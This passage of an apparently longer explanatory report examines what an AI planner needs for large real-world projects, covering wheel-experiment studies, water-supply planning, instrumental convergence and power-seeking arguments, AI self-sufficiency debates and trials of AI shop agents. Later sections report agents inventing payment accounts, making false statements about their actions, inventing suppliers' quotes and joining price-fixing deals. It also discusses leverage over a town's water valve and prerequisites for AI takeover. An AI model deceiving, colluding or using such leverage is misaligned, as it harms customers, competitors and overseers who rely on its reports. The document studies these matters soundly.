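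These cases have other possible explanations. Franklin had to feed far more people in one place than a Netsilik camp did, and some of his men may already have been ill. Historians also disagree about how much nardoo contributed to the deaths at Cooper Creek. But the explorers were intelligent and wanted to stay alive, and King's survival is hard to explain without the help he received.

People who use such methods may not know why they work. Henrich's example is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, people scrape it, grate it, wash it and leave it to stand for days before cooking. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste, and a cook who skipped the other steps might notice no harm for years. Someone who experimented would therefore probably decide most of the work was pointless. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* replies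 that copying without understanding works only while the situation stays the same. If the usual materials run out, someone who knows what each step is for has a better chance of finding a substitute.

### The wheel experiment

The manioc recipe must have improved at some point, and Henrich's account leaves open how much understanding that took. According to ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019), most scholars credit such improvements to intelligence, arguing that people can invent useful tools because they reason about causes better than other animals. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether technology can improve without that understanding by having a succession of people try to improve a device.

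The device was a wheel that rolled on its axle down about a metre of sloping rails. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could go in any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements. Seventy students in Lille took part, in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster. Everyone except the first person in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The students earned more money for faster wheels, and also if the next person in the chain did well.

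The speed depends on the wheel's *moment of inertia* and its centre of mass. The moment of inertia measures how hard the wheel is to set spinning, and a weight of mass *m* at a distance *r* from the axle adds *mr*² to it. Moving all four weights from the outermost position, about 37 centimetres from the axle, to the innermost, at 6.5 centimetres, divides their contribution by about 33. Placing the top weight and the one on the downhill side further out than the others shifts the centre of mass so that the wheel starts faster. The best arrangement is a compromise, because moving these two weights outwards also increases the moment of inertia.

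On their last attempts, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the metre. The fifth students averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The best possible speed was about 154, so the chains had achieved roughly 70 per cent of the possible improvement.

To measure understanding, the researchers showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel would be faster, or whether there would be no difference. Five pairs differed in their moment of inertia and five in their centre of mass. The wheels had become much faster, but the students' understanding of them had not improved. The first students averaged 4.60 out of 10 and the fifth students averaged 4.47, while random guessing would have given 3.33.

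In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 15 got one about inertia, 17 got one about the centre of mass, only 6 got one that covered both, and 18 got one that covered neither. Students who read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw how unbalanced wheels performed. They did better than other students on questions about inertia and worse on questions about the centre of mass. Theories about the centre of mass had the opposite effect.

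Similar evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Cultural evolution* (2021) discusses interviews with the Hadza, who hunt with bows in Tanzania. The results suggest that people can develop sophisticated bows without fully understanding how the bows work.

### The case for technical reasoning

Some researchers think the participants in the wheel experiment were more capable than its results suggest. In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud argue that most accounts of technological progress focus on social abilities such as teaching and imitation, and neglect *technical reasoning*, the ability to reason about physical objects and how they work.

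*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak's account of the dispute, criticizes the test of understanding. "No difference" was always a wrong answer, but the students didn't know this. If they expected the three answers to be about equally common, they might have chosen it for about a third of the questions and lost those marks regardless of what they understood. Osiurak's team in Lyon rebuilt the wheel, removed this option and wrote longer tests with 24 questions each. They found that understanding increased with speed. This counters the claim that understanding doesn't improve, but it doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster, because people who inherit better wheels may simply learn more from them.

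A third version, with 90 participants in Gothenburg, had mixed results (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). Scores on the original questions, without the "no difference" option, rose only slightly and had no clear relation to wheel speed. But the participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test missed what participants had learned, because they had learned to build wheels but were tested on comparing them. This is a fair criticism, although the theories aren't a clean measure of understanding either, since each participant had read the previous one's theory and could copy the good parts. Högberg and colleagues also point out that participants chose the positions on a computer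 and never touched the wheel, whereas a bow-maker learns by handling wood for years.

In a later study, *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex avoided having to measure understanding by varying how much there was to understand. They put 450 people into chains of five and paid them up to 40 pence per attempt. One group adjusted a simulated wheel. Another adjusted four sliders that gave the same payments as the wheel, but weren't told about a wheel. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the payments at random among the arrangements, so participants couldn't predict a good one by reasoning.

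Payments rose even in the third group, by about 1.3 pence per generation. Luck and memory are enough to produce such a rise. Suppose one arrangement in 20 pays well and nothing indicates which. A person with five attempts has a 0.23 probability of finding a good one. A chain of five people has 25 attempts, which raises the probability to 0.72. The chain benefits as long as people keep a good arrangement once they find it.

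Reasoning helped too. People with the sliders earned about 11 pence more per attempt when there was a pattern to discover. Part of this advantage was accidental, because people like to start with symmetrical arrangements, which happen to work well on this wheel. In a second experiment with another 450 people, Saral and colleagues changed the weights and asked for the slowest wheel that would still roll. This removed the accidental advantage and reduced the difference to about 4 pence. Most of the remaining benefit came in the first three generations. A rough idea of what matters helps people get close to the best arrangement, but it isn't precise enough to identify the last small improvements. Knowing that the task involved a wheel didn't raise payments in either experiment, which counts against Osiurak's view that progress depends on a special ability to reason about physical things.

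The students in Lille hadn't worked blindly either. Olivier Morin, who wasn't involved in the study, pointed out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that they avoided changes that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. All of the wheel experiments also began with a working design, and inventing something may take more reasoning than improving it. In a basket-making experiment described in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, the researchers thought that first-time makers relied on predicting the results of their actions.

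### Whether people succeed because each has a good model

Premise 4 is weakest if it means that each person has a good model of the world and succeeds because of it. Thwaites could read about the chemistry of iron, but medieval smiths, who didn't understand it, made better iron. Franklin's officers had charts and instruments that the Netsilik lacked, but the Netsilik fared better. The smiths and the Netsilik had inherited methods suited to the task.

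Yudkowsky's answer to Ngo, that people who grow up without culture fail to develop properly, doesn't cover these cases. The explorers had grown up in a rich culture and were capable adults, but they lacked particular knowledge that other people had accumulated over generations.

Inherited methods such as the manioc recipe can replace a world model only while goals and circumstances stay much the same. A defender of the premise could say that the group has the model even if no member does. The recipe does contain information, since people are unlikely to have washed and soaked a poisonous root in the right way by chance. But like the greenhouse regulator's table, it is a ready-made response to one problem. A cook couldn't use it to predict what would happen without the washing, and it might not work on a different poisonous plant.

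People also build things that nobody has built before, and then they do need predictions. The designers of a dam have to work out what it will do in a flood larger than any on record. One specialist models the river, another models the concrete, and the builders add skills that neither specialist has. Premise 4 is still plausible for the group as a whole, but it doesn't follow that anyone in the group understands the whole project.

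Individual intelligence still matters when people inherit methods from others. Other animals have lived beside iron ore for far longer than people have, and some learn from one another, but none has accumulated the methods needed to smelt it. The experiments suggest that even a rough understanding of causes helps people accumulate methods faster. It also helps them recognise which methods are worth copying.

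A person's own model therefore has to be better when other people can supply less. A toaster manufacturer can order steel without knowing how to smelt it. Thwaites had ruled out ordering steel, so he had to learn about furnaces.

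## What a planner needs to carry out a large project

Few projects are as solitary as Thwaites's toaster. Someone planning a large project has to combine their own knowledge with money, machines and other people's help, and keep all of this going for months or years. Water supply is a good example because people have been building it for thousands of years and every stage is easy to describe.

### Supplying a town with water

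Suppose each of a town's 20,000 residents uses 150 litres of water a day. A planner, which could be an engineer, a company or an AI, wants to bring the water from a spring 10 kilometres away and 60 metres above the town. If a storage tank evens out demand over the day, the pipe has to carry about 35 litres per second.

The planner first has to survey the site. It needs to know how much water the spring gives in a dry summer, and whether the route crosses a ridge higher than the spring. Then it has to choose a pipe. Friction uses up some of the 60 metres, and the height lost is

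$$h = f\,\frac{L}{D}\,\frac{v^2}{2g},$$

where *L* is the length of the pipe, *D* is its diameter, *v* is the speed of the water and *f* is a measure of friction, about 0.02 for this pipe. A pipe 20 centimetres wide would lose 62 metres, so it couldn't deliver enough water. A pipe 25 centimetres wide would lose 20 metres and leave 40 metres of pressure in the town.

Choosing the pipe requires little more than knowledge. Most of the other stages also require resources, such as money and machines, and the cooperation of people who could refuse.

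| Stage | Knowledge | Means of acting | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey the site | Where to measure, and in which season | Instruments, transport | Landowners who allow access |
| Predict physical effects | Friction, pressure, depth of frost | Time to calculate | Almost none |
| Buy materials | What the pipe must withstand, and who makes it | Money | Suppliers who deliver |
| Obtain permits | What each official and landowner requires | A way to send documents and payments | Their consent |
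| Direct workers | Which jobs have to come first | Diggers, a way to give instructions | A crew able and willing to do the work |
| Notice and repair errors | What the pressure should be | Gauges, valves, spare pipe | Residents who report leaks, a repair crew |

A single task can involve all three. If a worker closes the valve at the bottom of an iron pipe in less than about 20 seconds, a pressure wave travels up the pipe and adds roughly 70 metres of head to the 40 already there, which could burst a pipe built to withstand 100. To prevent this, the planner has to know about the wave, the valve has to be able to close slowly, and the worker has to follow the instruction to close it that way.

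A planner can sometimes use one resource to make up for a lack of another. A robot digger means fewer workers have to agree to dig, although someone still has to sell the digger and repair it. A planner with enough money can hire a surveyor who knows the hills. But a better understanding of friction won't help if a farmer refuses to let the pipe cross a field. Premise 2 concerns only the planner's knowledge, which alone would be enough to design the project but not to build it.

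### Two hundred steps in a row

Large projects are also difficult because they are long. Suppose this one has 200 steps, the planner gets each step right with probability 0.99, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the probability of success is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13.$$

If the planner catches and corrects nine in ten of its errors, each step leaves an uncorrected error with probability 0.001, and the probability of completing all 200 steps successfully is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. Correcting errors at this rate raises the number of steps at which the planner becomes more likely to fail than succeed from 69 to about 690.

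Real errors often share a cause. Suppose the planner's map shows the spring 25 metres higher than it is. Dozens of later decisions will repeat the mistake, and checking them against the map won't reveal it. A pressure gauge in the town would, but only after the pipe has been laid. Good planners therefore look for checks that don't rely on the same information as the work, and try to make them while mistakes are still easy to correct.

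A planner also has to remember what it is doing. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an AI that could run experiments well for hours or days but would lose track of its purpose after a week or a month. Ngo thought this could happen because long-term memory is a specific skill that an AI might not acquire unless its training rewarded it. Yudkowsky recalled an earlier language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold one. A planner trained on week-long jobs would need about a hundredfold increase to manage a two-year water project.

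### What is worth finding out

A planner can't investigate everything, so it has to estimate which facts are worth learning. Suppose there might be enough water underground that the town doesn't need the spring. Wells would cost £2 million and the pipeline £5 million. The planner thinks the wells have a 60 per cent chance of providing enough water. If they don't, the town will have to pay for the pipeline as well, for a total of £7 million.

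Going straight to the pipeline costs £5 million. Drilling the wells first costs 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = £4 million on average, so it is the better choice if the planner can't find out more. But if a test hole could show in advance whether there is enough water, the planner would drill the wells only if there was and otherwise build the pipeline, and the average cost would fall to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = £3.2 million. The difference, £800,000, is the *value of information*, and it arises only because the test might change what the planner does. A test that costs £100,000 is therefore well worth buying. If the planner were already 99 per cent sure that there was enough water, the same information would be worth only £20,000, which is less than the test costs.

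Yudkowsky gave this kind of reasoning as one reason why science is harder than mathematics to separate from action. To design an experiment, a system has to search for an action whose results would depend on which hypothesis is true. He accepted that analysing data from a particle collider that somebody else built and ran would require meaningfully less of this reasoning. Ngo thought understanding of the real world comes in degrees, from physics equations that are almost pure mathematics to people moving around in bodies, and that an AI could have a little of it. The water planner could let a contractor drill the test hole, but it would still have to work out that a hole was worth drilling.

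### A model smaller than the world

Like Emmy in Demski and Garrabrant's example, the planner is part of the world it is trying to change and can't store all of it. This is a problem for the standard theory of learning from evidence, in which a reasoner starts with many complete possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with its observations. Alexei can do this with his video games, but Emmy can't store even one complete world, so the true one is never among her hypotheses.

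Suppose the planner considers only two possibilities for the ground under a stretch of the route, soft soil and rock, when an old mine actually runs beneath it. As the ground sinks, the planner may become increasingly confident that the ground is soft soil, because soil explains the sinking better than rock does. It can't discover the mine while it compares only those two hypotheses, however much evidence it gathers. It can still keep some money in reserve, and treat an observation that is unlikely under both hypotheses as a reason to look for a third.

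Leaving out details also makes planning possible. When full, the pipe contains about 10³¹ water molecules, and the friction formula replaces them with a few numbers. This works until minerals build up inside the pipe. If *f* rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the water loses 31 metres instead of 20. The formula can't predict when this will happen, so the planner needs a second model, of the water's chemistry. Demski and Garrabrant list moving smoothly between models at different levels of detail as an unsolved problem.

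The planner also has to model some of the effects of its own actions. If it publishes the route before buying the land, the owners may raise their prices, and a cost estimate based on last year's prices would then be too low.

### Why resources help with almost any goal

Most of what the planner needs for the water supply would also help with other projects. Money, diggers and a road into the hills would be just as useful to someone building a hospital or a ski resort. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used this reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an early argument for instrumental convergence. He expected even a robot built only to play chess to acquire resources and protect itself, unless its designers took steps to prevent it.

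The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that people often accumulate wealth for social reasons, such as status, and that a machine might not have these reasons. But he thought a very advanced machine would still have a use for extra matter and energy, because it could turn them into whatever served its goal.

This doesn't depend on any particular psychology. Yudkowsky suggested imagining a machine with no mind that somehow produces whatever outputs lead to more paperclips. If owning a factory leads to more paperclips, that is a fact about factories, and any sufficiently powerful search for ways to get paperclips will find that option.

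But a useful resource isn't always worth acquiring. Suppose a pipe factory costs £20 million and saves £50 on every metre of pipe. It would save only £500,000 on this town's 10 kilometres, so the planner should buy pipe from a supplier. The factory pays for itself only after 400 kilometres. An agent that wants to supply one town therefore has little reason to build heavy industry, though one that wants to supply every town in a country might. The decision depends on whether a resource returns more than the agent uses to get it, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem also implies.

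Delegating the search for resources can also work against the planner's own goal. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent whose goal is to save the world, which creates a second agent only to make money. The second agent may suggest plans that look profitable but would destroy the world to make even more money. Similarly, if the water planner sets up a purchasing system that selects only for low prices, it may end up with thin pipe.

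### Knowing what power would bring about

An agent has to understand the effects of having power before it can seek power as a means to its goal. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls this understanding *strategic awareness* in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). An agent has it if the models it uses for planning represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Carlsmith lists strategic awareness separately from advanced capability and from the ability to make and carry out plans.

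Suppose the water planner controls the valve on the town's only supply. A model of hydraulics is enough for it to predict that closing the valve will stop the flow. If it also models the residents, it can predict that they would pay a great deal to have the valve reopened. A planner that can predict this has some strategic awareness, but it won't necessarily threaten anyone, since an honest engineer can make the same prediction.

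It is hard to plan a whole project without some strategic awareness, because the project depends on other people's cooperation. To obtain permits, the planner has to know who can stop the work and what would persuade them to let it continue. A system that only chooses pipe diameters doesn't need this knowledge. But getting a planning officer's signature takes much less strategic awareness than controlling a government, so an agent could have enough for one project but not for much larger ambitions.

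### From hand-axes to nuclear power

Yudkowsky thinks skills such as these tend to come together. His evidence is that humans built nuclear power stations using abilities that had been selected for making hand-axes and scheming. He suggested that once our ancestors were clever enough, they gained most from outwitting each other, which required them to model other people's minds. They might then have used the same ability to model their own minds and improve their thinking. If he is right, selection for a narrow purpose in one environment can produce abilities that work almost anywhere.

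Ngo answered that special conditions shaped people, whose ancestors spent their days surviving in physical bodies instead of solving mathematics problems. Genes also carry too little information to pass on what parents know, so every child has to learn about the world again. Ngo thought that if genes could carry more, individual people would be much worse at unfamiliar tasks. Yudkowsky agreed with all of this but disagreed with Ngo about how much it matters for AI. When Yudkowsky brought up nuclear power, Ngo replied that hand-axes lead to nuclear power only if each generation also has to keep learning new goals.

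A trained network doesn't face the same limit, because engineers can copy everything it has learned. It could become very good at designing pipes by storing what works, with less pressure to learn quickly in general. But no stored design accounts for the mine under the route, so a planner in charge of real projects still needs to learn quickly, and developers have a reason to train it to do so.

Ngo suggested asking, for any task, how much extra reward a system would get from starting to model people, compared with getting better at the technical work. A system rewarded only for designing pipes that carry enough water in a simulation gains nothing from modelling people, but one rewarded for finished water supplies will do better if it understands landowners and work crews. The human example shows that general abilities can grow out of narrow tasks, which makes Yudkowsky's view plausible for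 planners trained on whole projects. It is weaker evidence about systems trained on one stage.

It is also evidence about groups, since no one person has all the skills needed to build a power station. An artificial mind might make up for this by running as many copies of itself, since the other copies could receive whatever one learns about welding without years of practice. But copies are likely to make the same mistakes and overlook them in each other's work. If copies caught only half of each other's errors instead of nine in ten, the probability of completing the 200 steps would fall from 82 to 37 per cent.

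### Whether AI systems could run their own industry

The copies would still depend on people for pipes, electricity and computer chips. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a demanding test of whether AI systems could do without people. An AI population is *self-sufficient* if its systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power lines and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and then into chips, and find new materials as old sources ran out. Cotra thinks today's systems clearly can't do this, but that AI systems more likely than not will be able to within ten years.

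A system that needs people has a reason to keep at least some of them alive and working. Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, listed the ability to carry on without human support as one of four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, in Scientific American in May 2025.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the AI journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI could become self-sufficient. Lee gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it will happen within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee didn't know exactly why, but he suspected the reasons were reliability, repairs and thin profits.

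Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by their "brains", so better AI would make existing bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and heal when cut. He imagines a robot that has to return to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. He expects companies to prefer simpler machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, with a person nearby to do the rest. The rest would still take a lot of people, because it includes work in mines, in crawl spaces and up telephone poles all over the world.

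Lee and Cotra also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee asked how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thought it could take decades. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial incentive to train AI on what chip workers do, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn as a newcomer would, by reading, trying things and doing the job badly at first. The financial incentive is weaker for the many suppliers behind the chip factories, where automating each job would bring less profit.

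### How fast such an industry could grow

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) asks what would happen if AI could do all the mental work people do and could operate machines. It uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would achieve little, because nobody would be free to work in them. If factories could also produce workers, the economy could put most of its output into growth.

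As a simplified example, suppose £100 worth of mines, factories and robots produces £110 worth of new ones in a year, while £10 worth wears out. The stock then doubles every year. Binder calculated that the real mix of industries could double its output in about a year at the fastest, or in less than two years once he allowed for construction time. If half of what was produced went to people instead of growth, output would double every 20 months. The first doubling from today's economy would take several years, because there are few robots and few of the machines that make them.

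Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. Working day and night, it would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At that wage, Lee's robot with the bad elbow would do only about $5,000 worth of work before each return to the factory. It could still be profitable if each repair cost much less than $5,000, but not if each repair cost most of the price of a new robot.

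Binder also answers Lee's point about the last few per cent of a job. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. There would be enough people, but they might not have the necessary skills or live near the mines that need them. An economy that still depends on human workers also isn't self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

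Chips may be a harder limit. In a discussion of Binder's longer calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a reader suggested that the world might struggle to double its production of advanced chips every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, and that it could allow for long delays by building more chip factories. He added that he hadn't studied the problem in detail, and that grouping chips with other products in his data might obscure it. A small share of total cost doesn't rule out a bottleneck, because a system can fail for lack of one cheap part.

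Binder assumes the step that Cotra and Lee disagree about most, and he says that current AI is not close to it. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, though the calculation does weaken one objection, that factories and raw materials multiply too slowly even with unlimited labour.

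AI systems' dependence on people would probably end gradually, if it ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, although AI systems could design them and manage the builders. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar point about machine industry in space, where it expects the main obstacles to be engineering and organisation rather than a lack of raw materials.

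Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra suggested that a thousand unskilled workers might then be enough, with robots doing everything else, but Lee thought it would take tens of millions. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes.

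## How well artificial agents do practical work

Researchers have tried AI agents on jobs that resemble parts of a large project, such as buying stock, managing staff, planning production and handling objects. An agent can fail at this work for different reasons. For example, a robot told to close the valve at the bottom of a town's water pipe might not know that closing it quickly causes a pressure wave. Reading more about pipes would help with this failure of knowledge. It would not help if the robot knew about the pressure wave but forgot the instruction (memory), misjudged how far the valve had turned (perception), jerked the wheel (dexterity), or believed a stranger who claimed the engineer wanted the valve left open (judgement about people).

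### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the company's AI models, ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. Anthropic ran the trial with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents. According to Willison, in *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers on Slack, the office messaging system, while people stocked the shelves.

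The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* adds that the agent invented an account on the payment service Venmo, and that on 1 April it insisted it could deliver products in person while wearing a blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave the agent better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, browse suppliers' websites, set itself reminders and take payment before ordering. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) shows that weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Because the models and the tools changed together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Anthropic thinks one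 of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Some of the early failures probably came from missing information rather than poor reasoning, since the agent couldn't notice that it was selling an item at a loss without seeing what it had paid for it.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise the first. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But the supervisor approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, and refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots.

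Many of the remaining failures involved people. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until somebody mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. The law was probably in the models' training data, since it is a well-known oddity, but they didn't apply it. When another employee reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire that employee as a security guard. It had no authority to hire anyone, and its offer of $10 an hour was below California's minimum wage. It also accepted, without evidence, one person's claim that an entire part of the company had voted the same way in a poll. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who just wants to be nice.

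Anthropic doesn't report how a human shopkeeper would have done with the same customers, so the profits show that the agent improved, but not how close it came to a competent person.

### A shop on a street

Anthropic's employees were unusual customers for the AI-run vending machine in their office, since many of them enjoyed trying to trick it. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the experiment grew into AI-run shops and cafes within a year. One of them is Andon Market, which Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs gave $100,000 to an agent called Luna, which runs mainly on Claude models, and told it to make a profit.

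News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the AI agent Luna chose its store's stock, advertised jobs, interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off, and arranged rubbish collection and a burglar alarm. Luna still relies on people at Andon Labs, which signed the lease, formally employs the staff, monitors the agent and steps in when it breaks the rules.

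After five months, the shop had just over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). It had taken in about $20,000, and running the AI had cost about the same amount. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000, but that figure may be the money left. Luna's pricing probably didn't help. It charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. But the rent is $7,500 a month and the shop took in about $4,000 a month, so it would have lost money even if all its stock had been free. Many new shops run by people also lose money in their first months, and there was no similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

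Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* that the AI agent Luna can do the individual tasks, such as buying goods and finding staff, but that something more strategic may be missing. Beyond these individual tasks, a shopkeeper has to notice when sales can't cover the rent and change the business in response.

Luna's clearest failure of memory concerned an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon Labs had to prompt it to look for the policy. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

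Memory doesn't explain all of Luna's errors. In July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded no problem. Entrepreneur reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. Luna also offered to send an employee money through Venmo, although it had no Venmo account, much as Claudius had invented one a year earlier. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists other errors, including false statements about what Luna had done and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan.

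### A simulated year of selling drinks

Andon Labs can test many more models in a simulation. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens during a run but can see only about 69,000 at a time. It writes more than twice that in an average simulated day, so most of what it knows about earlier days has to come from notes and summaries.

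In a February 2026 test reported by Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 ended a simulated year of running a vending machine with just over $8,000 on average, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a test with competing machines that summer, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two tests may not be comparable. Both Claude results are far below the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, though that figure doesn't come from a person actually running the machine.

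More reasoning doesn't always help. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor. At its highest setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled its limited memory faster, so it had to replace its history with a summary more than twice as often. It did much better with less reasoning, probably because events stayed in its memory for longer. But it still did worse than its predecessor, so memory was only part of the problem.

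Some of Opus 5's profit came from conduct that would be risky or illegal in a real business. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, and it joined price-fixing agreements and then broke them. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of US law, but it later moved towards similar agreements. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of the competitive test.

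Success in the simulation has carried over only partly to real shops. The office business became profitable as the models and tools improved, but the street shop hasn't, and its agent behaves in almost the opposite way to Opus 5. The simulated machine costs $2 a day to keep in place and has no employees, so an agent never has to decide what to do about a worker who is always late. Lukas Petersson, the other founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that more ruthless models made more money in tests. But a real shop that withheld refunds would lose customers and might end up in court, so it is not clear that ruthlessness would have saved Andon Market.

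### Planning a factory in a game

In the video game Factorio, the player mines ore, smelts it, and builds machines that make parts for more machines. Jack Hopkins, Mart Bakler and Akbir Khan turned the game into a test for artificial agents in *Factorio Learning Environment* (2025). The agents wrote short Python programs that placed and connected machines, and they read the results as text because they couldn't see the screen. In one setting they received supplies and had to build a factory that made a particular product at a set rate. In the other they started with very little and had to build the largest factory they could.

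The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed fewer than a third of the set tasks. In the open-ended game it discovered that electric drills would speed up mining, but no model managed to automate the production of electronic circuits.

This was mainly because the models were poor at spatial reasoning and error correction, which better knowledge of the recipes wouldn't have fixed. A circuit takes one iron plate and three copper cables, and one copper plate makes two cables. Each step takes half a second in the same kind of machine, so three cable machines supply exactly two circuit machines. It is harder to arrange the five machines, with the belts and mechanical arms between them, so that nothing blocks anything else. The models often put machines too close together to leave room for the connections. They also tended to repeat a command that had just failed instead of finding out why.

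The study doesn't compare the models with people, though many players finish the game by launching a rocket, which requires far more complicated factories. The models are now old, and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 suggests that newer ones would do better, but building a factory is a much broader task than solving one of that test's small puzzles. Real factories also have problems that the game leaves out, such as parts that don't quite fit and suppliers who send the wrong parts.

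### Paid work at a computer

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent can do a freelance job well enough for a paying client. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real projects that professionals had already completed. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* says the projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Scale AI, the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

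Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes agents that had a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a powerful graphics processor when the work needed one. A second agent criticised the first one's work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5.

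When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in July 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in the ranking of 10 November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The next two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent. The Center for AI Safety says the best score has been doubling every three months, which fits these figures. The doubling can't continue for long, because two more would take the score past 100 per cent. Some of the gain also came from better tools, such as the critic.

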